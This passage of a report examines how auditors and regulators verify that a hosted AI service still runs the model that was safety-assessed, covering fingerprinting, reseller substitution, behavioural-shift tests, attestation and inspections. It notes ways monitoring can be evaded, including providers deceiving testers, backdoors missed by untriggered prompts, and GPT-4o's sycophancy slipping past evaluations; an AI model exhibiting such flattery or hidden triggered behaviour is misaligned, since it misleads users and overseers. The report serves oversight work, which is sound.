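Fang and colleagues tested 16 commercial models against one another. KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class, and flagged none of the 16 genuine models. LLMmap, adapted to the same task, wrongly flagged five of the 16. A later round of 28 tests of KBF on genuine models also produced no false positives, but with only 44 tests in total, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence. The most expensive check, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67.

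KBF avoids false accusations partly by ignoring the settings that FLIPS is designed to identify. In one experiment, it accepted all nine hosts of quantized models, including some that used 4 bits. Some 4-bit formats remove many of a model's refusals, so a KBF match supports only the audit findings that do not depend on such settings.

KBF is also less reliable when a service runs a better model than it claims. It missed 13 of 85 such cases, because a stronger model can reproduce many of the same facts as the weaker one. Resellers have little reason to give customers more than they paid for, but hosts replace old models with newer ones, as Together AI did in January 2026.

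A reseller might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations with eight pairs of models, two rounds of questions detected this 95% of the time once the cheaper or comparable substitute handled a large enough share of requests. That share ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair. The test would often miss smaller shares.

The stored answers also need renewing. All 16 models still matched their own fingerprints after seven weeks, but by day 179, GLM-5's new answers contradicted 16.5% of its original ones, up from 4.2%. A regulator still using the old fingerprint would have accused every honest GLM-5 reseller. It should recheck the developer's own service before accusing anyone else.

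### What resellers serve under a model's name

In some countries, the leading developers do not offer their services or customers find it hard to pay for them. Resellers provide access instead, often without disclosing where they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. From September to December 2025, they audited three popular ones and tested eight models on each.

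LLMmap, used with an extended library, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%) to a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from its fingerprint. Some of the mismatches suggest cost-cutting. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its non-reasoning one.

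The strength of this evidence depends on how often LLMmap is wrong. In a controlled test on six endpoints whose models they knew, Zhang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 3%, which would produce fewer than one false alarm among 24 genuine endpoints. Fang and colleagues found a rate of 5 in 16, which would produce seven or eight. Zhang and colleagues also applied Model Equality Testing, which found a difference from the official service for nine of the 11 mismatched endpoints on every set of questions they tried. Most of the 11 therefore probably did differ from the official service, though this does not confirm which models they ran.

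At least two of LLMmap's identifications look doubtful. It matched two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints to GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Yet on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model of that size is very unlikely to score so high, given that Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% on the same problems. The matches were also poor. On LLMmap's distance scale, the two endpoints were 20.9 and 23.5 from the nearest fingerprint, while the official GPT-5 was 13.1 from its own. It is more likely that both endpoints ran a configuration missing from the library, perhaps an altered GPT-5, and LLMmap returned the closest entry.

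Fang and colleagues found a similar problem in 2026 with a method less prone to false accusations. KBF flagged 12 of the 42 endpoints they checked on 11 reseller platforms. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive models in the survey. Seven platforms offered Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version failed on one. Neither study sampled resellers at random, so their results do not show how common substitution is across the market.

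A service can be matched to the right model and still perform much worse than the original. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash on all three services that Zhang and colleagues audited. Google's own service answered 83.8% of a set of US medical licensing questions correctly, but the resellers' versions answered only about 37% correctly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had disabled or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A regulator that relied on the name would have thought the resellers' versions were more than twice as accurate as they were. Testing each service on 20 of the medical questions would almost always have exposed the difference, because Google's service would have answered about 17 correctly and the resellers' about seven.

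## Deciding what a detected change, or the absence of one, means

An alarm from change detection may be false. It may also reflect a real but harmless change, for instance if the provider has moved the model to new chips without affecting anything the audit covered. Or the model may have stopped refusing requests it used to refuse. A month without alarms is also ambiguous, because the model may not have changed or the test may have missed the change.

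### How many false alarms to expect

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a common threshold for a single experiment, it would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changes. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored 189 endpoints in 2025, flagged 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. An auditor who used the 5% threshold would therefore investigate about 500 false alarms for each change like those they flagged.

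The auditor can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the test will then miss more real changes. To average one false alarm a year, an hourly test needs a false alarm rate of about 0.011%. A permutation test at that threshold needs many thousands of random splits, because 1,000 splits cannot distinguish a p-value of 0.01% from one of 0.1%.

Another option is to act only after several alarms in a row. If the tests are independent, three consecutive false alarms at the 5% threshold will occur about once a year, while a lasting change will keep raising alarms. With 77% power, the test takes about five hours on average to produce three alarms in a row. With 20% power, it takes about six and a half days, so it would probably miss a change that lasts only a few hours.

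Tests that share a baseline are not fully independent, so the auditor should measure the real false alarm rate in the first days after the audit, ideally while the provider confirms that it is making no changes.

### From an alarm to a decision

After an alarm, the auditor should first repeat the test by collecting new answers with the same account, region and settings, and comparing them with the audit-day baseline. A clean repeat usually means that the alarm was false, but some faults come and go. One of the bugs that Anthropic traced in 2025 depended on how many requests a server was processing together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If alarms recur more often than the false alarm rate predicts, the auditor should treat the service as changed, even if many repeats are clean.

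The next step is to send the same prompts from other accounts and regions, and through other hosts. Ristea and Mavroudis list several reasons why users of the same model name may get different configurations, including gradual rollouts, experiments on some users, country-specific rules and account-specific policies. This comparison works best if the auditor also took baselines from those accounts, since the differences may already have existed on audit day.

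For a model with several hosts, Leshin and colleagues calculate how far each host's answers are from the pooled answers of all the others, then divide by the median distance across hosts. A host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the typical host. If one host's ratio jumps, that host has probably changed something. A model update that reaches the hosts at different times appears as a series of spikes, but one that reaches them all at once may not show up, because all the hosts' answers shift together.

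The auditor can then look for a cause in the hardware or the serving software. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that learns how a model's answers vary with the serving program, the type of chip and the *attention backend*, the code for the calculation that relates tokens to one another. At temperature 0, it identified all three without error for each of three models. It needed as few as 10 prompts to identify the serving program, and close to 100 for the chip type and the attention backend. An auditor can train such a classifier only if the model's weights are public, because training requires running the model on every combination of program, chip and backend.

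*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) describes an experimental design that also works on closed models. It compares answers at temperature 0, then with random sampling under fixed settings, and finally with each system's default settings. If an auditor finds a difference only in the last comparison, the provider has probably changed its defaults.

A change caused by hardware or software can still be harmful, as Anthropic's bugs showed. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports substantial differences between serving programs that ran the same open models on the same hardware with the same prompts.

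The auditor therefore has to test the audited behaviour itself, and should do this first if the behaviour could cause serious harm. Suppose the model refused 97% of 1,000 harmful requests on audit day and refuses 96% of another 1,000 today, and the tolerance is a drop of two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points. The drop could be due to chance or could exceed the tolerance, so the result doesn't justify leaving the assessment in place. With the same rates but 4,000 requests each time, the interval would run from 0.2 to 1.8 points. The refusal rate would almost certainly have fallen, but by less than the tolerance, so the assessment could stay in place.

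The auditor should also ask the provider which layers changed, when, and for which users. The request should include the dates and the public prompts that revealed the difference, but not the private prompts. Providers often decline to answer such questions from researchers, though the EU's AI Office can demand documents.

| What the auditor finds | What happens to the assessment |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests find no difference, and alarms are no more frequent than expected | It stands, and the auditor logs the alarm |
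| The configuration has changed, but every audited behaviour is within its tolerance | It stands, and the auditor adds a new baseline while keeping the old one |
| Some findings fail, or the change affects only one host, region or group of accounts | The auditor withdraws those findings, or limits the assessment to the services that still match |
| The provider has replaced the model, a critical finding fails, or nobody can explain the change and the tests are too small to settle the matter | The auditor repeats the audit |

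A replacement model needs a new audit even if it passes all the stored tests, because those tests could miss a new problem, as OpenAI's evaluations missed sycophancy in GPT-4o.

### The behavioural shift test

The confidence interval in the refusal example is valid only for a single comparison at a sample size chosen in advance. An auditor who recalculates it after every batch of answers, and stops at the first bad result, will raise too many false alarms. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that lets the auditor check the results after every batch and has a built-in tolerance for small changes. The test is intended partly for regulators who have certified a model and can access it only through an endpoint.

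The auditor needs a stream of prompts and a way to give every answer a *behaviour score* between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. Let P be the distribution of scores for the audited model, P′ the distribution for today's service, and ε the tolerance. The hypotheses are

H₀: D(P, P′) ≤ ε

H₁: D(P, P′) > ε

where D is a distance between the two distributions. A small neural network φ converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. It learns to give high numbers to scores typical of the audited model and low numbers to scores typical of today's service. The distance is the largest average gap that any such network can produce:

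D(P, P′) = max over φ of {E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)]}

Here b is a score from the audited model and b′ is one from today's service.

The test works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler who starts with a wealth of 1. For each batch of prompts, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by the *betting score*

S = Πᵢ [1 + φ(bᵢ) − φ(b′ᵢ)] / exp(ε)

where Π means multiplying over all the prompts in the batch. The network that places the bets has seen only earlier batches. After each batch, the software trains it again on all the scores collected so far. The test reports a change as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the auditor will accept.

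Suppose the tolerance is zero and the network has learned to assign 0.1 to a toxicity score of 0.05 and −0.1 to a score of 0.40. If the audited model's answer to a prompt scored 0.05 and today's answer scores 0.40, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2. If the scores are reversed, it is multiplied by 0.8. Equal scores leave the wealth unchanged.

If behaviour has stayed within the tolerance, the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). The gambler therefore cannot expect to profit, whatever the network's bets. A gambler who starts with 1 and has no expected profit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would give an average wealth above 1. This result, called *Ville's inequality*, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole series of tests, however often the auditor checks the results.

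With α set to 0.05, the test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If the tolerance is zero and each batch of 100 prompts multiplies the wealth by 1.35, the wealth is 14.9 after nine batches and 20.1 after ten, so the test reports a change after 1,000 prompts. In practice the factor varies, and the wealth can fall.

A tolerance ε slows this growth. If ε is 0.002, the same answers multiply the wealth by 1.105 per batch, and the alarm goes off after 30 batches. If ε is 0.0038, the factor falls to 0.92, so the wealth shrinks and the alarm never goes off.

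### The toxicity experiments

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral) on unsafe answers to remove their safety training, and made ten altered versions of each. They scored answers with Perspective API, a tool that estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. With zero tolerance and α at 0.05, they tested every version 48 times on up to 2,000 prompts. The test detected even the versions closest to the originals in almost 80% of runs, and more distant versions took fewer prompts to detect.

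To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Over 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. In the same test on the ten altered versions of Llama 3, one had a false alarm rate of 8% and the other nine had no false alarms. Twenty-four runs are too few to measure a 5% rate precisely, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence.

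The experiments queried the original and altered models side by side, but an auditor of a closed model usually has only stored answers from the audited version. The auditor should use each stored answer only once, because the network could otherwise learn the chance features of the baseline, which could produce a false detection. Testing 100 prompts a week for a year would therefore require 5,200 stored answers.

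The test can also miss a change that affects very few prompts. Richter and colleagues give the example of a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the scores stay the same. The test also needs a reliable score, and the researchers note that there is no settled way to measure some behaviours, such as deception.

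### Who should set the tolerance

Richter and colleagues tried several ways to choose the tolerance ε. The strictest accepted only as much difference as a change of sampling settings makes, which gave 0.0038 for toxicity in Llama 3. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, the test detected all five versions in every run at low tolerances. At the other extreme, they set ε to 0.076, the distance between Llama 3 and a version tuned to refuse less, so an auditor who chose that value would accept the less cautious model.

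The same rule can give very different tolerances for different models. In a translation experiment, the researchers set the tolerance at the difference made by adding a few worked examples to the prompt. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test almost always detected a switch to another model, Aya-23-8B, within 100 samples. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the tolerance was 0.0604, and ten runs of up to 600 samples found no significant difference from a larger Aya model. The measured distance can also grow as the network trains on more data. A regulator therefore could not set a fixed tolerance, such as 0.0038, and expect it to mean the same thing for every model.

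The provider should not choose the tolerance alone, because a loose one lets it avoid new assessments. An auditor who earns fees from new assessments has an incentive to prefer a strict one. The regulator should set the limit before the audit, using a measure of behaviour that a court could understand, such as a refusal rate. The auditor can then work out which ε corresponds to that limit by testing open models altered by known amounts.

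A limit of this kind could express the legal idea of a material change as a number. The EU's Code of Practice requires an update when something materially undermines the company's safety justification. If the justification depends on the model refusing at least 95% of certain requests and the audit measured 97%, the tolerance is two percentage points. If the audit measured 95.5%, the tolerance is half a point, and the auditor needs a much larger test. In California and New York, large developers could publish such limits when they describe how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

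Numerical limits cannot cover everything that might be material. For example, a new tool could create a risk that none of the stored prompts measures. The behavioural shift test reacts to improvements as well as deterioration, so the auditor has to check which way the scores moved. An auditor with separate limits for several behaviours needs a separate test for each. Richter and colleagues suggest running these in parallel with a stricter threshold. With five behaviours and an overall false alarm rate of 5%, each test would use an α of 0.01, and the wealth would have to reach 100.

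### What a month without alarms supports

How much a negative result shows depends on the test's power. Suppose an endpoint has a 7% chance of changing in a given month, close to the rate Chauvin and colleagues observed in 2025. The auditor runs one test at the end of the month, with a 5% false alarm rate, and finds no difference. If the test has 77% power, the chance that the endpoint has changed falls from 7% to 1.8%. If the test has only 8% power, as Model Equality Testing had against 8-bit storage in one Llama model, the chance barely falls, to 6.8%. An auditor who reports that a service is unchanged should therefore state which kinds of change the test could have detected, and how reliably.

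A test can also have high power against one layer of the served configuration and none against another.

| Layer | Requests that could reveal a change |
|---|---|
| Weights and precision | Almost any prompt, often even a single letter |
| System prompt | Most prompts, though a narrow instruction may affect only its own topic |
| Filter on requests | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them |
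| Filter on answers | Requests that lead the model to write something the filter blocks |
| Tools and document retrieval | Tasks that need them |
| Routing by topic | Realistic conversations on that topic |
| Rules for certain users | Requests from accounts that the rules cover |

If an hourly test that prompts the model with the letter "x" raised no alarms for a year, the auditor would have good evidence that the weights had not changed, but almost none about whether the filters had.

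### No failures in 300 trials

Even when the prompts reach the right layer, a clean record does not rule out a rare fault. If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n independent requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest fault rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. That rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 300 requests without a failure, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures a day on a service that handles a million requests daily.

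Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, an auditor who sent 300 requests at random would have had a 9% chance of missing it. Ruling out a rate of 0.8% takes about 375 clean trials, and ruling out 0.18%, the peak rate on Amazon's Bedrock, takes more than 1,600.

These figures assume the auditor would recognise every affected answer, but misrouted answers often look normal. They also assume the trials are independent. Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so 300 messages in one conversation might test only one route. In the worst case, ten messages from each of 30 accounts count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 10%. The auditor should spread the requests over many accounts and start a new conversation each time.

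### Filters and routes that depend on the topic or user

Some services deliberately send certain conversations to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing such a system in ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the service might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

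An auditor who sent algebra questions before and after the launch of this system would probably have found no difference, even though a user in distress might have received an answer from a different model. To detect that change, the auditor would have needed a baseline of conversations on emotional topics, including long ones, because the system could switch models partway through a conversation.

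OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes similar routing for programmers. If automated detection mistakes their work for a cyberattack, or if they work in security, OpenAI may send their requests to GPT-5.2 instead of the model they chose. Some safeguards also depend on the customer's record, because OpenAI says it takes action when suspicious cybersecurity activity in an organization's traffic exceeds a set threshold.

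Safeguards of this kind can distort the audit itself. An auditor who sends hundreds of requests for attack code may cross the threshold partway through, so the early answers come from one configuration and the later ones from another. Comparing the first and last answers of each session would help reveal this. The auditor should also repeat some requests from an account with an ordinary history, since most users have never sent a batch of harmful prompts.

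### Changing labels and steady logprobs at OpenAI

Ristea and Mavroudis logged OpenAI's system_fingerprint label in 2026 and found that it changed constantly, whereas Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs on OpenAI's endpoints in 2025 and detected no change. OpenAI may have changed its practices between the two periods, but both results could also be true of the same month, because the studies measured different things.

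The label describes the system behind an answer, including its infrastructure. OpenAI expected infrastructure updates to change the label a few times a year (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023), far less often than Ristea and Mavroudis observed.

Answers can differ even when the label is the same. In OpenAI's example, five requests with the same seed, temperature 0 and the same label produced four different texts.

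Logprob tracking measures the answers, but it averages them over 24 hours and compares one day with the next. If OpenAI spreads its requests over dozens of groups of servers, each with its own label, both days contain roughly the same mix, and the averages hardly move even though the label changes from one request to the next. The alarm rule also allowed for each endpoint's usual variation, so constant rotation among the groups would have counted as normal noise. A large and lasting change to the model would still have stood out. In the same months, the method flagged a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, so it could detect at least some changes in OpenAI's models.

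Ristea and Mavroudis counted labels without comparing the answers, so their data do not support their claim that the variation they found is enough to defeat tests that use a model's outputs as a proxy for the model. The absence of alarms in 2025 suggests that an outsider can still monitor these endpoints for large changes.

An auditor could test the connection directly, as long as OpenAI still returns both the label and the logprobs. The auditor would send one prompt many times, group the logprobs by label, and use a permutation test to check whether answers with different labels differ more than answers with the same label. If they do, the labels mark configurations that behave differently, and the auditor should take a separate baseline for each. Otherwise, the auditor can ignore new labels.

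## Proof of identity from inside the provider's systems

Outside tests cannot prove which model a service runs if the provider is determined to deceive the tester. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried text classifiers, benchmark scores, Model Equality Testing and logprob comparisons, and concluded that no software-only method was both widely applicable and reliable against a determined adversary. Some methods worked poorly even without deception. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing logprobs worked best, but it requires a trusted copy of the model and a service that returns logprobs. Cheaper and more sensitive tests have been published since, but the conclusion still holds because they too work only if the tester gets the same service as everyone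 else.

### The licence-plate argument

Richardeau and colleagues, who designed FLIPS for regulators, accept this limit and compare a fingerprint to a licence plate. Drivers can forge plates, but forgery is a crime that takes effort and carries risk, so plates still work in the vast majority of cases. They add that regulators have to justify any request for full access to a model and may wait a long time for it (see "Changes that call for a new assessment of general-purpose and frontier models"). Academic researchers and civil society groups cannot demand this access, so outside tests may be their only source of evidence.

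The argument is mostly right for routine supervision. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, Anthropic's bugs and Together AI's redirected model name were maintenance or mistakes, and none involved deceiving a tester. A regulator watching hundreds of chatbots needs a cheap way to decide which ones to examine, and a wrong match does limited damage if somebody rechecks the service later.

But plates work partly because the police can stop a car and compare its plate with the number stamped on the chassis. A regulator that relies on fingerprints needs both a similar power, such as the right to inspect a few randomly chosen providers, and a penalty for deceiving a test. Fingerprints are also easier to misread than plates. With 32 queries, FLIPS picks the wrong configuration about a quarter of the time even when providers are honest (see "Matching a service to a library of models already assessed").

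The argument fails for high-stakes certification. Suppose that one provider in 100 would deceive a test. Among 1,000 ordinary chatbots, that would leave ten false records, which a regulator might tolerate. But even one false certificate that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon could be disastrous. Providers seeking such certificates also have more to lose than the average chatbot operator, since a failed evaluation could delay a major product. The regulator should therefore not assume that they are honest, and needs evidence from inside their systems.

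### A published hash of the audited weights

The simplest evidence from inside the provider's systems is a hash of the model's weight files. The auditor computes and publishes this hash during the audit. Later, someone with access to the provider's servers hashes the files in use. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical to the last bit. Hashing should take only minutes, even for a model of several hundred gigabytes.

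An outsider cannot check whether the files running a hosted model match the published hash. The hash identifies the weights the auditor examined, but the public has to trust whoever reports that the servers hold the same files. If the provider makes that report, the hash specifies which weights it claims to be running but gives the public no more reason to believe the claim.

A hash of the weights also leaves out the rest of the served configuration. A provider could cover more by publishing a separate hash for each component, including the system prompt, the filters, the routing rules and the serving software. If only the prompt changed, the other hashes would still match, and the auditor would know where to start testing. The provider should add a random string to a confidential prompt before hashing it, since outsiders could otherwise guess the wording and check their guesses against the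 hash.

Any change to the hashed files, however small, produces a different hash. A harmless software update changes the hash just as completely as one that disables a safeguard, so the auditor still needs behavioural tests to decide whether a change matters.

### Secure hardware that signs its answers

A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's operator cannot read or alter what runs there. When the enclave starts, the chip measures the software by hashing it, then signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. The signed measurement is called an *attestation*.

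Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use attestation to connect an audit to the answers that users later receive. Their method works as follows:

1. An enclave starts, and the chip signs a measurement of its software along with a new encryption key. The auditor and the provider check the signature and compare the measurement with a published one.
2. The provider sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
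3. The enclave runs the tests and produces a signed record that links the hash of the weights, the hash of the tests and the result. The record goes into a public log.
4. To serve users, another enclave fetches this record and loads the weights. If their hash differs from the one in the record, the enclave stops.
5. Every answer comes with a signed statement that covers

hash(M) ∥ p ∥ x ∥ R

where M is the model, p is the user's prompt, x is the answer and R is the audit result. The bars mean that the four items are joined together before signing.

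Ristea and Mavroudis note that attestation protects against concealed updates as well as routine ones, because the evidence concerns the configuration and not its outputs. Unlike outside tests, attestation also doesn't depend on sampling. If a provider sends a small share of requests to a different model, an outside tester may never encounter it, but each affected user would receive an answer without a valid statement for the audited model.

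Attestation covers only what the chip measures. In this design, the statement has no separate entry for a system prompt or a filter, so the provider would have to include both in the measured software. A filter that runs on another server would need its own enclave and attestation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described a similar two-stage audit and listed how to enforce filters as an open question. Tools are even harder to cover, because attestation can include the code that searches the web but not the pages it finds. Attestation also does not show that the measured software works properly. A new compiler with a bug like Anthropic's would produce a new measurement, but the measurement would not reveal the bug.

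If the full model is too large for the enclave, the method lets the provider quantize it there, have the smaller version audited and serve the original. Auditors should treat this optional step with caution, because the signed record proves only that the smaller version came from the original, not that the two behave alike, especially in what they refuse. An auditor who used this step would have to test both versions or limit the findings to the one tested.

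Attestation requires trusting the chip's maker instead of the provider's word. This is an improvement if the two are separate companies with different interests. But the prototype of *Attestable Audits* ran on Amazon's own secure hardware, and Amazon also sells access to AI models. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each user can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the weights or the test questions.

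Even a genuine attestation may describe the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a weakness in how deployed systems, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, link attestations to a user's connection.

### What attestation costs

Running a language model in an enclave was slow and expensive in an early test. Schnabl and colleagues ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B in an enclave that could not use a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would have taken nearly three minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. By these prices, the enclave cost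 about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that fits the version without an enclave.

Newer GPUs can be part of an enclave, which removes most of this slowdown. In 2025, Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced total output by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15%.

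*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested much larger models on Nvidia's B200 chips. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, while standard serving software lost 30% to 40% because of settings that an operator can change. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% on four chips. The largest model tested had 397 billion parameters and ran on eight chips in one server.

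Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the slowdown is small, but each comparison used the same server and changed only the protection. They measured how much encryption slowed the server. They did not time the attestation, test whether the protection was secure or measure traffic between servers. The figures show that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation for a model that fits on one server. A provider that spreads a model over many servers would need further tests.

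Attestation on the newest chips is also incomplete. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer renting several linked Blackwell GPUs can verify the processor and the GPUs' protected mode, but cannot yet verify the software and routing tables that control the links between the GPUs.

### Attestation in use

Some providers already offer attestation to customers. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, describes a service called Model Vault Encrypted that attests the processor and the GPU. Customers can check that the hardware is genuine and that its security settings are correct.

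Other projects use enclaves for the evaluation itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on H100 chips. The trial kept each side's material hidden from the other, but covered only small systems that were not in public use. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells hosting in enclaves, describes a similar project with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The auditor's tests run inside the enclave, and the auditor receives the results but never the weights.

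*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company OPAQUE has published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for controlling where weights can run, but that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

There appears to be no public example yet of a provider or government using attestation to tie a deployed commercial model to its safety evaluation. Some companies attest the service and others attest the evaluation. To join the two, the serving enclave would have to check its weights against the hash in the evaluation record. Ristea and Mavroudis expect this to take considerable engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI. The provider would also have to consent, so a regulator that wants this check for high-risk models will probably have to make it a condition of certification.

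### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which keeps them hidden but makes any later change to them detectable. For each answer, the provider then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

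This kind of proof requires trust in the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not in a chip maker. However, it shows only that the provider used the committed weights. An auditor still has to confirm that these are the weights that passed the safety tests, for example by requiring a proof with every test answer. The proof also covers only the calculations the provider includes in it. It can include the system prompt, sampling settings and filters, but each one adds to the computation required.

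The main obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Schnabl and colleagues described them in 2025 as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, which was already very slow. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still thought the proofs needed more research before anyone could use them at scale. They may become practical sooner for a small component, such as a filter, than for a large language model.

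### Recomputing a sample of answers

Another check, which takes less computing, is to recompute some of the answers. The provider records every request and answer, along with the system prompt and settings, and publishes a hash of the day's log. After that, the auditor chooses entries at random and runs them through the audited weights on a trusted computer. The provider cannot alter the chosen entries, because the log would no longer match the published hash.

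If as few as one in 1,000 logged answers came from another model, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the rule of three. On a service with a million requests a day, recomputing that sample would add about 0.3% to the day's computing.

Recognising the affected answer is harder. Cai and colleagues tried the simplest version of this check with two small open models, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B. They sent 100 prompts to several commercial services at temperature 0 and ran the same prompts on their own copies of the models. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and hardware. One different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

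A better method is to feed the recorded answer back into the audited weights and measure how probable each of its tokens was, so that an early difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison. Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities differed slightly between H100 and A100 chips and between serving software, so the auditor still has to allow for some variation. If the allowance is too wide, a lightly quantized model could pass.

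Recomputation shows that the logged answers came from theweights, prompt and settings. It covers the filters only if the auditor reruns them too, and it misses any request that the provider leaves out of the log. Auditors could test whether the log is complete by sending their own requests and looking for them in it. The public has to trust the auditor and the computer used for the check, and users have to accept that an outsider may read a small sample of their conversations.

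### Inspection on site

An inspector in the provider's data centre can examine layers that no signature covers. The inspector might choose servers at random, hash the weights they have loaded, and compare the prompts, filters and routing rules with the provider's change log. A colleague could send requests from outside while the inspector traces which servers handle them. Engineers could explain any differences on the spot.

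An inspection covers the whole served configuration, but only on the servers inspected and on the day of the visit. It can miss a change made the next morning or a server the inspector does not know about. Brundage and colleagues consider it very difficult to ensure that inspections miss nothing, because a change as small as disabling a safety feature can have large consequences. They suggest supplementing inspections with rewards for whistleblowers and an account of all the company's computing power.

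Another option is to keep inspectors on the premises, as US regulators do at nuclear power plants and the most important banks. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar arrangement on 12 September 2026, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in development. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings, though Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information.

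Critics doubt that such evaluators would stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also objected to the redactions.

These objections are weaker against identity checks than against safety judgements. An inspector's sympathies have little room to affect a finding on whether two hashes match, and the inspector can publish that finding without revealing a trade secret. Rotating inspectors would further reduce the risk of bias. Chiodo also warns that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. That warning applies fully to identity checks, because an inspector who doesn't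 know how requests reach the model could easily hash files on the wrong server.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines several of these methods in a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word. The scale covers the whole company, including its security and decision-making, but each level implies a different way of checking that the public uses the audited model.

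| Level | Main access | How auditors check the deployed model | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal information | They rely largely on the company's statements | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | They compare statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
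| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | They monitor behaviour, deployments and computing continuously | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
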